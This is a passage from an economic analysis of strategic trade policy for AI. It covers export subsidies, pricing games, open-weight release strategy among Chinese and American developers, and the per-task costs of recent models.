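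A lagging state would therefore benefit most from a ban on export subsidies, if the ban also applied to the leader. The World Trade Organization already bans such subsidies for manufactured goods, but Wang argues that governments will comply only if the penalty outweighs the gain. Canada and Brazil, for instance, accused each other for years of subsidising aircraft exports. Rules written for goods also may not cover a model that customers use over the internet.

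### Other limits on the gain

The calculations so far assume that a unit of public money costs the country exactly one unit. But taxes also discourage work and investment, and Brander cites estimates that raising a dollar costs the economy between $1.17 and $1.56. At $1.17, the laggard's best subsidy falls from 12.5 to about 4, and the country's gain falls from 35 to less than 6. At $1.33 or more, no subsidy is worthwhile. *Cost asymmetries in international subsidy games* (1990) reaches a similar but more general conclusion that subsidies pay only if public money is surprisingly cheap, and only for companies that would be highly profitable anyway. Foreign shareholders further weaken the case for a subsidy because their share of the extra profit leaves the country.

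The best subsidy also depends on the number of companies, because a subsidy makes a country's exporters compete harder with each other as well as with foreigners. With two identical lagging companies against one leader, the best subsidy would be zero. With three, the government should tax exports to keep its companies from undercutting one another. Against three leaders, a subsidy is worthwhile only if there are fewer than four lagging companies. By Gul's count of developers, China is well above that limit. If Beijing cared only about export profits, the best policy in this model would be to restrain its AI companies.

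A subsidy also has no effect on the leader unless the laggard can supply more. If the laggard is already using all its chips to supply 16.7 units, a subsidy of 12.5 per unit costs the government 208 and changes neither the price nor the leader's sales, and the company keeps the money. It could try to buy chips from other domestic companies, but they would then have fewer. Brander describes a model by Dixit and Grossman in which several export industries compete for a fixed number of scientists. If the industries are alike and cannot use other workers instead, subsidising all of them equally brings no benefit, because none can expand unless another shrinks. A shortage of chips could limit companies in the same way in a country that cannot import enough of them.

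### If suppliers compete on price

Eaton and Grossman raised a more basic objection in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986). They found that a government should often subsidise exports if companies compete by choosing quantities, but should generally tax them if companies compete by choosing prices.

To see why, suppose the two models are imperfect substitutes. Each supplier sells 100 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Unit costs are again 10 for the leader and 30 for the laggard. Without a subsidy, the leader charges 42.7 and the laggard 50.7. With a subsidy of 12.5 per unit, the laggard lowers its price to 44, and the leader responds by cutting its own to 41. The laggard's sales rise from 41.3 to 53, but its profit, after subtracting the subsidy, falls from 854 to 742.

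The effect of a subsidy depends on how the leader responds. When the suppliers choose quantities, the leader responds to the laggard's subsidy by selling less, which helps the laggard, but when they choose prices, it responds by charging less, which hurts the laggard. When suppliers choose prices, the lagging country would do best with a small export tax of about 2.8 per unit, which would lead both the laggard and the leader to charge more.

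The objection is about profit, but the subsidy still wins market share. In this example, each extra unit the laggard sells costs its country 9.6, so a government would pay the subsidy if it valued an additional foreign user more than that.

It is hard to tell whether AI companies compete by choosing prices or quantities. *Inferring Conduct to Guide Strategic Trade Policy* (Bian, Head and Orr, 2025) gives the example of airlines, which post fares but also decide how many flights to run and how large the planes should be. AI companies similarly post prices but have to arrange much of their computing capacity in advance. In one of the paper's simulations, a country with the larger exporter loses 4.4% if it subsidises in the mistaken belief that companies choose quantities, and 1.5% if it taxes in the mistaken belief that they choose prices.

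For a country with the smaller exporter, the best policy in the same simulation is a tax in both cases. Bian and colleagues assume that buyers spend a fixed total on the two products. Under that assumption, a rival with more than half of the market responds to competition by supplying more, just as the leader in the previous section's contest tried harder against a stronger laggard. The leader's retreat in the first example therefore depends on the shape of demand as well as on whether firms set prices or quantities.

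Customers also do not treat AI models as identical. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured capability. Yet closed models processed an average of 80% of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models (Nagle and Yue, 2025). This evidence is limited, because OpenRouter has less than 1% of the market and many open models are not Chinese. Still, if a discount that large leaves most use with the expensive models, a modest subsidy would probably move fewer customers than it does in the first example, where any two units are interchangeable.

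Subsidies for research may be more reliable than subsidies for sales. In Spencer and Brander's model, from *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, governments first set subsidies for research and development, then companies decide how much research to do, and finally the companies compete in the market. Each government has a reason to subsidise, but the countries are jointly worse off when all of them do. Brander reports that Bagwell and Staiger later found a case for research subsidies under both price and quantity competition, as long as the research lowers expected costs without making them more uncertain. But Leahy and Neary (2009), in *Multilateral subsidy games*, found that governments subsidise investment too much under both kinds of competition if the products are close substitutes and little knowledge leaks to rivals.

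Trade rules largely prohibit governments from paying firms for each unit of manufactured goods they export, which gives governments a reason to subsidise capital instead. Spencer (1988) compares the two kinds of subsidy in *Capital subsidies*. For an AI company, a capital subsidy might be a cheap loan for a data centre.

Unlike a subsidy on each unit, a grant towards training a model does not change the company's most profitable price or quantity, because the company pays for training once, however many customers it serves. But the grant can determine whether the company is in the market. Suppose that training costs the laggard 400 in the first example. Its sales would bring in only 278 above running costs, so without help it stays out. The leader then has the market to itself, charges 55 and earns 2,025. A grant of 122 is just enough to bring the laggard in. The price falls to 46.7 and the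 leader's earnings fall by 681, more than twice as much as they fell under the subsidy on each unit.

### Winning customers for later

These examples cover a single period, so they leave out any profit that new customers may bring later. AI suppliers seem to need that later profit to justify low prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1% price cut raises use by only slightly more than 1% in the short run, so revenue hardly changes while the extra requests add to costs.

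Switching costs are one reason for a supplier that sells at a loss to expect profits later. Suppose serving a customer costs 10 a year, and a rival sells an equally good model for 12 a year. The supplier charges 6 in the first year and loses 4. If the customer would have to spend 9 on rewriting and retesting its software to switch, the supplier can charge just under 21 in the second year and earn nearly 11.

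A customer who foresees this will refuse, since it would pay 27 over two years instead of 24. To win this customer, the supplier must charge no more than 3 in the first year. At that price it earns 4 over the two years, the same as if it had charged 12 in both. Cheap introductory offers therefore bring extra profit only from customers who do not look ahead or who care much less about next year's price than the supplier does.

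*Export Subsidies and Oligopoly with Switching Costs* (To, 1994) applies this idea to governments. In its model, if switching costs are significant, buyers are impatient, and companies and governments are patient, governments subsidise exports in the first period and tax them in the second. Otherwise, they tax exports in both periods. Even if the conditions hold, each country is worse off when both subsidise, because they compete away much of the value of a captive customer.

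Politics can also make switching harder. Kallio's *Export subsidies in an imperfectly competitive market when market share matters* includes political considerations among the switching costs of countries that import wheat. A government that has built its public services on another state's AI models might face similar switching costs.

A second reason is network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. A popular AI model attracts compatible tools, tutorials and engineers who know its quirks. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1986 that a technology with a sponsor, an owner willing to spend money promoting it, can beat a better technology without one. If both have sponsors, however, the technology that will be better in the future has the advantage. This puts the state that is behind in AI at a disadvantage, because the leading models have very rich sponsors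 and customers may expect them to stay ahead.

Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that small early events can decide which of two competing technologies wins. Suppose customers arrive one at a time. Half of them consider the leader's model worth 10 more than the laggard's, and the other half think the reverse. Each existing user adds 1 to a model's value for everyone who comes later. Once the laggard's model has over 10 more users than the leader's, every new customer chooses it, including those who would otherwise prefer the leader's. A state that used a subsidy to gain this lead could then end the subsidy. But the leader usually begins with more users, so the same process may lock the laggard out before its subsidy has any effect.

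Both arguments are weaker if customers can change models easily. *Flooding the AI Frontier*, by bturtel, argues that lock-in does not exist for language models because they all work with ordinary language, and switching often takes a single edit to a program. That claim is too strong for a company that has spent months adapting a model to its work, but it fits the finding in *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, though the leading models change frequently. A customer may well depend on one model at a time and still leave when a better one appears.

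Suppliers can also learn from use, as they find faults and get better at running their servers. In the first example, if every unit a supplier sells this year lowers its unit cost next year by 0.2, then without a subsidy the leader sells more, learns more, and widens the cost gap from 20 to 24. With the subsidy of 12.5, the gap widens only to 21.5. With a subsidy of 20, the suppliers sell 30 units each and the gap stays at 20, while the laggard's net profit this year is 300, still more than the 278 it would earn without a subsidy.

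Learning therefore strengthens the case for a subsidy more clearly than switching costs do, because it does not depend on customers being short-sighted. A protected home market can have a similar effect. In a model by Krugman, described in *Oligopoly and Trade* (Leahy and Neary, 2010), a company's unit costs fall as it produces more, so shutting out imports also raises its market share abroad. But an AI developer learns most when customers use its model on the developer's own servers. As bturtel notes, if an American company hosts a Chinese open-weight model, the Chinese developer sees none of the requests.

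### Telling low prices apart

To the buyer, it makes no difference why a model is cheap. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that importers should welcome low prices whatever their source, as long as foreigners bear the cost of creating them. The reason matters more to a rival or a government that wants to know whether the price will last. There are at least four possibilities:

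| Reason for the low price | How the supplier covers its costs | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low costs | From what customers pay | Unsubsidised hosts charge similar prices for the same model |
| Subsidy | A government pays part | Grants, cheap loans, or power and computing below the market rate |
| Loss-leading | Investors or other products pay until customers become profitable | Losses per customer shrink, or customers go on to buy other services |
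| Predatory pricing | Higher prices after rivals have left or cut back | The plan loses money unless rivals are driven out, and new ones could not easily enter |

Several of these can be true of the same company. Loss-leading pricing is also called penetration pricing when a supplier uses it to enter a market. Unlike predatory pricing, it can be profitable even if every rival stays in business.

An investigator who looks only for sales below cost can miss a subsidy, because a subsidised price may still be above the supplier's cost. In the first example, the subsidised price of 42.5 is well above the laggard's unit cost of 30. Even a state that chose a subsidy of 32 to hurt the leader would lower the price only to 36, which is still above cost.

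Whether a developer sells below cost also depends on whether training is counted. Suppose a developer spends 600 on training and then serves 400 customers at a cost of 1 each. At a price of 2, it covers its running costs but loses 200 overall. If training is counted, many companies would look predatory while they were growing, including some in the leading state.

Prices charged by independent hosts can help show whether a developer's price covers its running costs, because a host without subsidies has to pay for its own chips and electricity. If such a host can run a Chinese open-weight model profitably for about what the developer charges, the developer's price probably covers its running costs, though this wouldn't show who paid for the training. The prices have to come from about the same month, since the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen about a thousandfold, according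 to a 2026 version of the OpenRouter research by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis. A price that would have meant heavy losses a year earlier may now be profitable.

Under trade law, a company is "dumping" if it sells abroad for less than it charges at home, after subtracting transport costs. Leahy and Neary show that companies do this in ordinary competition, without subsidies or any plan to drive out rivals, because they absorb part of the cost of reaching foreign customers. A model that is free everywhere has no such price difference, but authorities can also compare prices with costs when home prices are unreliable.

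Since the Supreme Court's *Brooke Group* decision of 1993, American courts have required a predatory pricing claim to show both a price below some appropriate measure of cost and a realistic prospect of recovering the losses later. The second requirement is a serious problem for the claim that China is using cheap models to destroy American AI companies. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* compares the release of Chinese open-weight models to dumping and adds that the effect is permanent, because nobody can take back a published model. But if so, Chinese developers also cannot raise the price of those models later, because anyone could keep hosting them at cost.

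The strategy could still make sense for a state that cared more about reducing American research than about recovering its money. The essay claims that China hopes to slow American developers by taking away their profits and eventually overtake them. Evidence for this would have to come from the government's decisions, especially the terms of any aid, because the companies would set much the same prices if they were only trying to win customers. Payments for each foreign user would suggest a plan to win markets abroad, while cheap electricity for every data centre in the country could be worthwhile even if no foreigner used a Chinese model.

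## When giving a model away helps the side that is behind

A company that publishes its model's weights gives up more than one that charges a low price, because rivals can study the model, improve it and sell it themselves. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) work out in *Why Open Source?* when this can still be the best choice in a race. Each player, a company or a country, decides whether to open its model. Opening it brings bug fixes and extensions from outsiders, and a reputation that attracts researchers. Rivals gain too, because they can learn from the model. The winner takes everything, so each player cares only about how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival.

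### The open-release game

Let d be a player's position in the race if nobody opens, δ what a player gains by opening its own model, and Δ what a rival gains from this. If every model is closed, player i's payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival:

dᵢ − max dⱼ

If player i alone opens, its payoff becomes

(dᵢ + δᵢ) − max(dⱼ + Δᵢⱼ)

where max picks the highest value among the rivals j. Opening is therefore worthwhile if

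δᵢ > max(dⱼ + Δᵢⱼ) − max dⱼ

For the giveaway to help, the player's own gain has to exceed the rise in its best rival's position. The best rival may be a different player afterwards, if one of the others learns enough to overtake the rest.

Suppose three players are at positions 10, 6 and 5. If the runner-up opens its model, it gains 1, the leader gains 0.3 and the third player gains 2. Only the best rival counts in the runner-up's payoff, and that is the leader. The runner-up therefore opens its model, because it gains more than the leader does. Its deficit shrinks from 4 to 3.3, although the third player draws level with it at 7.

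The leader would also gain 1 by opening its model, but the runner-up would learn more from the best model and gain 3. The leader's advantage would shrink from 4 to 2, so the leader keeps its model closed.

The third player may also open its model. Suppose this adds 1 to its own position, 0.3 to the leader's and 2 to the runner-up's. With both followers open, the leader is at 10.6, the runner-up at 9 and the third player at 8, so the leader's advantage over the runner-up is down to 1.6. Each follower has gained 1 from opening its own model and 2 from the other follower opening its model.

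Now suppose the runner-up starts at 9.8 and the third player at 9.5, with the same gains as before. If the runner-up opens its model, the third player jumps to 11.5 and overtakes everyone. The position of the runner-up's best rival then rises by 1.5, which is more than the 1 the runner-up gains, so it keeps its model closed. The other two keep theirs closed for the same reason.

The condition does not depend on the runner-up's own position, so the runner-up does not close simply because it has caught up. If it alone moved up to 9.8 and the third player stayed at 5, it would still open. It closes in the tight race because the third player is near enough to the front to pass the leader with its help. Mladenovic and colleagues expect lower-ranked players to open because leaders can learn little from their models. That is plausible, since a model that is months behind has less to offer a developer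 at the frontier, but it is an assumption about the size of the gains.

In a second version of the game, players can open partly, for instance by publishing weights but not the training code and data. In the tight race, the runner-up would open about 29% of the way if the others stayed closed. At that point, the third player would be level with the leader. A developer that publishes its smaller models but keeps its best one closed makes a similar compromise.

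### Lost sales, new customers and misuse

The payoffs in this game include only technical progress, and leave out lost revenue, government subsidies and misuse of the model. In the first example, opening its model raises the runner-up's payoff by 0.7. If opening also lost it sales that it valued at more than 0.7 units of progress, it would stay closed unless a subsidy or new business made up the difference. The leader usually has far more sales to lose, which gives it another reason to stay closed.

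Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, made much the same argument in March 2024, when the company's Kimi models were still closed. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes an interview in which Yang said that giving away a leading model would very likely be irrational, but that laggards might do it because their models had no value otherwise.

Moonshot decided to publish the weights of its later Kimi models because the first had attracted so little interest, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* (2026). In August 2025, after the release of Kimi K2, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, described openness as a mixture of belief and market strategy. He said that publishing the weights helped Moonshot find customers, such as a startup that might train K2 to do legal work, but did not help it improve its base model, the general-purpose model from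 which developers make specialised ones.

This fits poorly with the open-release game, in which outsiders' technical help is a large part of the gain. Moonshot seems to have benefited mainly from becoming better known. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, also had a closed flagship model in 2024. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite an interview in which Z.ai's product director, Li Zixuan, explained why it switched to open models. The success of DeepSeek's R1 had convinced Z.ai's leaders that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money from hosted access. Li added that Americans would not accept hosted access from a Chinese company. Z.ai therefore had few American sales to lose.

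Publicity also helps companies raise money. The newsletter AI Proem's *China and the US are Running a Different AI Race* (2025) reports that Chinese startups in all sectors raised barely $11 billion in venture capital in the first half of 2025, while American investors put $100 billion into AI alone. Strong open models helped the startups Z.ai and Baichuan persuade Alibaba and Tencent to invest. An American startup with rich investors has less need to prove itself this way.

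A developer that cared about the harm users might do with its model, or feared punishment for it, would need a larger gain to justify giving the model away. Moonshot appears to take misuse somewhat into account. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company reduced the model's hacking ability before it published the weights.

### Selling something else around a free model

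Commoditising a product means making it so widely available from interchangeable suppliers that none can charge much more than it costs to supply. A company can profit by commoditising a product that its customers need alongside its own. Suppose a business will pay up to 10 for a task that requires a model and computing power, and the computing costs 4 to supply. If the only good model costs 5 per task, a cloud company can charge at most 5 for the computing, so it earns at most 1. If a free model is good enough, the cloud company can charge up to 10 and earn up to 6.

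But it earns this much only if it has little competition. Anyone with enough chips can run a free model, and if several cloud companies do so, they push the price of the task back towards 4 and the customer keeps the gain. A company that pays to train a free model therefore needs customers to have some reason to run the model on its servers.

Alibaba, which owns China's largest cloud business, gives away its Qwen models in the expectation that they will bring in cloud customers. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for training and inference, and that companies selling only models struggle to make money from open ones. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and its AI-related revenue more than doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this growth to developers who build on Qwen. The revenue figures do not separate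 these developers from customers who would have rented Alibaba's servers anyway, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Chipmakers can gain in the same way. Nvidia built Nemotron 3 for its own chips and published the weights in March 2026. In China, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports, Huawei announced that its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems could run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Published weights let Huawei's engineers adapt their software to a popular model, which makes customers less dependent on Nvidia's software. Huawei gets this benefit from a model that Moonshot paid to train, whereas Nvidia pays for its free model itself.

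Moonshot has no large cloud business or chip division, so it needs another way to earn money from K3. It has found one in the licence. Lv described this as a modified MIT licence, but Moonshot AI gave K3 a licence of its own. Anyone may use, change and sell the model, with two main conditions:

- A company that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve months.
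- A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3".

Neither condition applies to internal use or to customers who use K3 through Moonshot or a host it has certified. A bank can therefore run K3 for its own staff without paying. But, as Interconnected points out, almost every cloud platform that resells models has revenue above $20 million.

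Moonshot wants up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from its K3 model, according to Reuters (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, The Jerusalem Post, August 2026). The talks were at an early stage, but Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with smaller platforms. The programmer Willison (2026) found seven hosts offering K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, most at Moonshot's own price of $15 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text). At that price, a 30% share would earn Moonshot $4.50 per million tokens, and the hosts would run the chips.

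K3 is free mainly for people who run it themselves, which few customers are likely to do, so its release gives away much less than it appears to. The agreements also carry a legal risk for Moonshot, because the US government can prohibit a contract with a Chinese company more easily than the download of a public file.

### Taking revenue from the leader

A free model could also leave the leading developers with less money for their next models. Kotasthane and colleagues list this as one of five possible explanations for China's open models. The free model only has to be good enough for most commercial work, and every customer who switches to it reduces the revenue of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

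Giving a model away hurts the leader more than selling it at a low price only if the free model attracts customers the cheap one would not, such as those who refuse to send their data to a Chinese company. In the first pricing game in this reference, the lagging supplier charged 1, and the forty customers who could use either model left the leader, whose revenue fell from 300 to 180. If the lagging supplier had given its model away, the same forty would have left and the leader would still have earned 180, but the lagging supplier would have earned 40 less.

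A single company also has little reason to pay for slowing a rival. If Moonshot's free model slowed OpenAI's research, every other developer would benefit as much as Moonshot. A government that wanted to weaken American AI would count all of these benefits, so this explanation fits a state better than a startup. The damage appears limited so far. Kotasthane and colleagues acknowledge that businesses still pay high prices for the newest American models.

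The same division between companies and the state applies to other benefits of openness. Cheung and Wang call Beijing's support for open weights a calculated strategy, because open models help Chinese chipmakers and let the government and military run AI offline on classified data. AI Proem argues that Chinese companies open their models for business reasons, and that the government mainly wants AI in every part of the economy. Both accounts can be true. The histories of Moonshot and Z.ai suggest that companies opened their models to become known, and Beijing had its own reasons to support a practice it had not started. That support has limits, since Chinese officials have discussed restrictions on the most advanced models.

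### Building on each other's releases

When the two followers in the open-release game both release their models openly, each gains more from the other's model than from releasing its own. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes something similar among Chinese developers. Luong is an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. In what Luong calls the digital loop, companies publish models, others adapt them, and the improvements feed into the next releases. DeepSeek, for example, built smaller versions of R1 on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, made a video-captioning model from a Qwen model, and in late 2025 the captioning model was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

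A company that starts from a published model saves money because it can skip the most expensive part of training. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, compares this sharing of models to a study group. Lee thinks Chinese companies cannot win with closed models, so they share, and all of them improve.

The leaders can learn from openly shared work without sharing their own. Luong credits R1 with popularising step-by-step reasoning and a design in which only part of a large model works on each request, both now standard in leading models. American developers can read about such methods as easily as Chinese developers can. The example's gain of 0.3 for the leader may therefore be too low, but a follower still narrows the gap as long as the leader gains less than it does.

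In Luong's second loop, cheap open models allow manufacturers to use AI for tasks such as quality inspection. This produces data that nobody can collect from the internet, and the data help to make better models for industry. Such models are often small and do not need the most advanced chips, so US export controls would do little to stop the process. China has more factories than any other country and would benefit the most.

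The evidence for this loop is thinner. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection reduced repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. That is evidence that AI is useful in a factory, but the loop also requires the factory's data to reach the people who train models. A manufacturer that downloads a model can keep its data to itself, and may prefer to if its competitors use the same model. Tang Jie of Z.ai called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered" in 2025. The government has set up a registry for public data, and companies can now list data as an asset in their accounts, but neither requires factories to share their data.

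*Two Loops* leaves open whether China's approach is a preference or an adaptation to necessity. The loops could make openness pay in either case.

### Which developers open their models

If being behind led developers to open their models, this should be visible in the United States and Europe as well as in China. The developers in this table were all behind the frontier, except OpenAI:

| Developer | Main business | What it does with its weights |
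|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | AI models | Published K3 and K3.1 Pro within two weeks of launch |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Publishes most Qwen models but sells Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service |
| ByteDance | Apps and advertising | Keeps its main Doubao models closed |
| Meta | Social media and advertising | Published its Llama models, but reportedly planned a closed successor |
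| Mistral (France) | AI models | Published a small coding model freely and a larger one with restrictions |
| Amazon | Online shopping and cloud computing | Published Ergo |
| Nvidia | Chips | Publishes models designed for its chips |
| OpenAI | AI models | Published gpt-oss but keeps its best models closed |

OpenAI fits the prediction about leaders, since it gives away only models weaker than its best. The prediction about followers is less accurate, because ByteDance is behind but keeps its models closed. Among the other followers, what a company sells besides models seems to matter a great deal, since Amazon, Alibaba and Nvidia can all earn money from the computing that a free model requires.

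Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese open models. In Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon is therefore behind in models, despite its enormous cloud business and its location in the leading state. Its position among companies explains the release better than its country's position does.

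Meta's behaviour fits the formula but not the simple rule. It published Llama while it was behind OpenAI, as the rule predicts. But in April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models and held back the most powerful one, and by the end of the year reports suggested that its next flagship would be closed, even though Meta had not taken the lead. Luong attributes this partly to Meta's fear that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had used Llama to improve their own models. This resembles the tight race in the example, where the runner-up closes its model because sharing it would help the third player overtake it.

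Mistral gave away its December 2025 coding models only in part. The smaller one had a permissive licence, but the licence for the larger one, Devstral 2, excluded companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Mistral can therefore become popular with small developers while charging the customers who can pay the most.

Alibaba is divided over whether to give its models away. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute there in January 2026. The technical team wanted to publish the weights in full, while managers cared more about revenue from hosted access. By August, Alibaba was also seeking a share of the revenue that major users earned from its new open model.

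A narrow gap does not always make a follower close its model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, as it had promised, even though the model was close to the best American one. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. The other leading American models scored 53.

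Moonshot may have expected the gap to widen again, and by early December it had grown to 11 or 12 points. The company had also built its reputation on open releases and would have disappointed users by stopping. But it has become less generous in other ways. In July 2025, K2's licence required only that very large users display the model's name, whereas K3's licence a year later required large hosts to make a deal. Moonshot also offered both K3 and K3.1 Pro through its own service before publishing the weights. These changes are in the direction the theory predicts, although Moonshot's plan to list its shares would also explain why it wants more revenue.

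### Do Chinese developers lack the chips to serve their users?

Chinese companies may also publish their weights because they cannot serve all their users themselves. A developer can collect enough chips for training over several months, but it needs chips continuously to answer requests, so export controls could limit its service more than its research. Hosts in other countries can run a published model on chips that the developer cannot buy.

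In the pricing game, suppose the lagging supplier has enough chips for only ten of the forty customers who would buy its model at a price of 1. If it keeps the model closed, it earns 10, and the other thirty customers stay with the leader, which earns 270. If it publishes the weights, other hosts can serve those thirty at the same price, and the leader's revenue falls to 180. The lagging supplier still earns 10 if it keeps its own ten customers, or 19 if the hosts also pay it 30% of their revenue. A supplier with chips for all forty would earn 40 by staying closed, so it would have more to lose by publishing.

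Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue that Chinese cloud companies have more inference capacity than they use, and that older chips are good enough for much of the work. They also point out that Alibaba, which has more computing power than any other Chinese cloud company, releases the most open models. Meta, which was not subject to export controls, also published Llama.

The argument about spare capacity is weak. Luong reports that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where local governments offered cheap power, ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity. But those idle servers may have the wrong chips for a model of K3's size, and they do not help a startup that cannot afford to rent them or has most of its customers abroad. Moonshot did run short of computing capacity. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) reports that demand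 surged within 48 hours of the model's launch, and the company had to stop accepting new users for a time.

Alibaba and Meta are better counterexamples. Both opened models without a shortage of chips, so a shortage cannot be the general explanation, though it could still matter for Moonshot. Alibaba, the company with the most computing power, has kept one of its best models for its own cloud, which offers some support for the idea that a shortage leads companies to open their models.

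A chip shortage was probably not Moonshot's original reason for turning to open weights, since it did so after its closed model had attracted too few users. By the time of K3, it had more demand than it could meet, and other hosts could serve the remaining users and pay Moonshot for the right to do so. The shortage thus meant that Moonshot gave up less business by releasing its weights than a company with spare servers would have. If so, tighter export controls would give Chinese startups more reason to let foreign companies run their models, while a larger supply of Chinese chips would give them more reason to keep their best models closed.

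## What makes Chinese models cheap, and how much of it is subsidy

A model's income has to cover the cost of running it and, over time, the cost of training and research. Low costs, thin profits and public money all help Chinese developers charge low prices. But the price gap has narrowed since the summer of 2026, and at the top of the market it has partly reversed.

### Prices per token and per task

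AI companies usually charge one rate per million tokens of input, the text a model reads, and a higher one for output, the text it writes. Comparing models by the cost of a completed task is better, since a model with low rates can still be expensive if it uses many tokens.

In August 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost about 3 cents per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, against 86 cents for Kimi K3, $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Chinese news site ifeng's *DeepSeek's New AI Model Has the Lowest Running Cost* (2026) reports these figures from Reuters. Fable 5 cost 105 times as much as V4-Flash, but it was also a much better model. V4-Flash scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, at least nine points below the best American models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model nearer the top, had no price advantage over the American model Grok 4.6, which cost the same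 per task and scored slightly higher, according to Artificial Analysis's *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

By October, the best Chinese model was no longer especially cheap per token either. Kimi K3.1 Pro charged the same rates as GPT-6.1 Sol and half those of Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison points out. The costs per task were further apart:

| Model | Index score | Price per million tokens (input, output) | Cost per task |
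|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (US) | 58 | $4, $20 | about $5.90 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 55 | $2, $10 | $2.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra (US) | 53 | $10, $50 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (US) | 52 | $2, $10 | $0.72 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China) | 45 | $0.30, $1.20 | $0.26 |

The OpenAI costs come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), published a few weeks before the other figures, so small differences in cost mean little. The figure for Opus 5.5 is derived from a Korean article, Song's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Costs 2.8 Times Less per Task than Opus 5.5* (2026).

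Kimi K3.1 Pro was much cheaper than Opus 5.5, but it cost nearly three times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the same token prices and scored three points lower. One reason is that it produced 150 million tokens of output during the tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Its predecessor, K3, was also expensive per task. On a set of long office tasks in July, it cost an average of $10.57 per task, more than Claude Opus 4.8. It took 83 turns to finish one, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol took 50, Artificial Analysis found.

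American prices then fell again. In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at a price 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compared models by score and cost per task. The models that no other model beat on both now all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on 206 difficult professional tasks, in fields such as chip design and law. OpenAI's models offered the best performance for the money at almost every level, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was only just among the best-value models, at the cheapest end.

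DeepSeek keeps a large price advantage in work that sends the model the same text many times. A software agent may include the same long document or program with each of a hundred requests, and suppliers charge less for text they have already processed and stored. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, calculates that rereading 500,000 stored tokens a hundred times would cost $0.15 with V4.1 Flash, $15 with Kimi K3, $20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 with Claude Opus 5.

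Franzen's price list also includes small American models about as cheap as DeepSeek's. GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, and one version of Meta's Muse Spark costs $0.10 and $0.20. Comparisons that show Chinese AI as ten times cheaper tend to set a mid-range Chinese model against the most expensive American one. For example, *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) compares Kimi K2.6 at $1.71 per million tokens with GPT-5.5 at $11.25.

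### What it costs to run the models

V4.1 Flash is cheap to run mainly because it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to just a few of them. According to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*, the model has 552 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so V4.1 Flash needs about 32 billion operations for each token, compared with 1.1 trillion if all its parameters were active.

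This design saves computing but not memory. Each token may need different experts, so the host has to keep all 552 billion parameters loaded. At one byte each, they fill the memory of at least seven H100 chips. The host needs many customers at once to keep those chips busy, which is one reason a large hosting company can usually serve an open model more cheaply than a firm that runs it alone.

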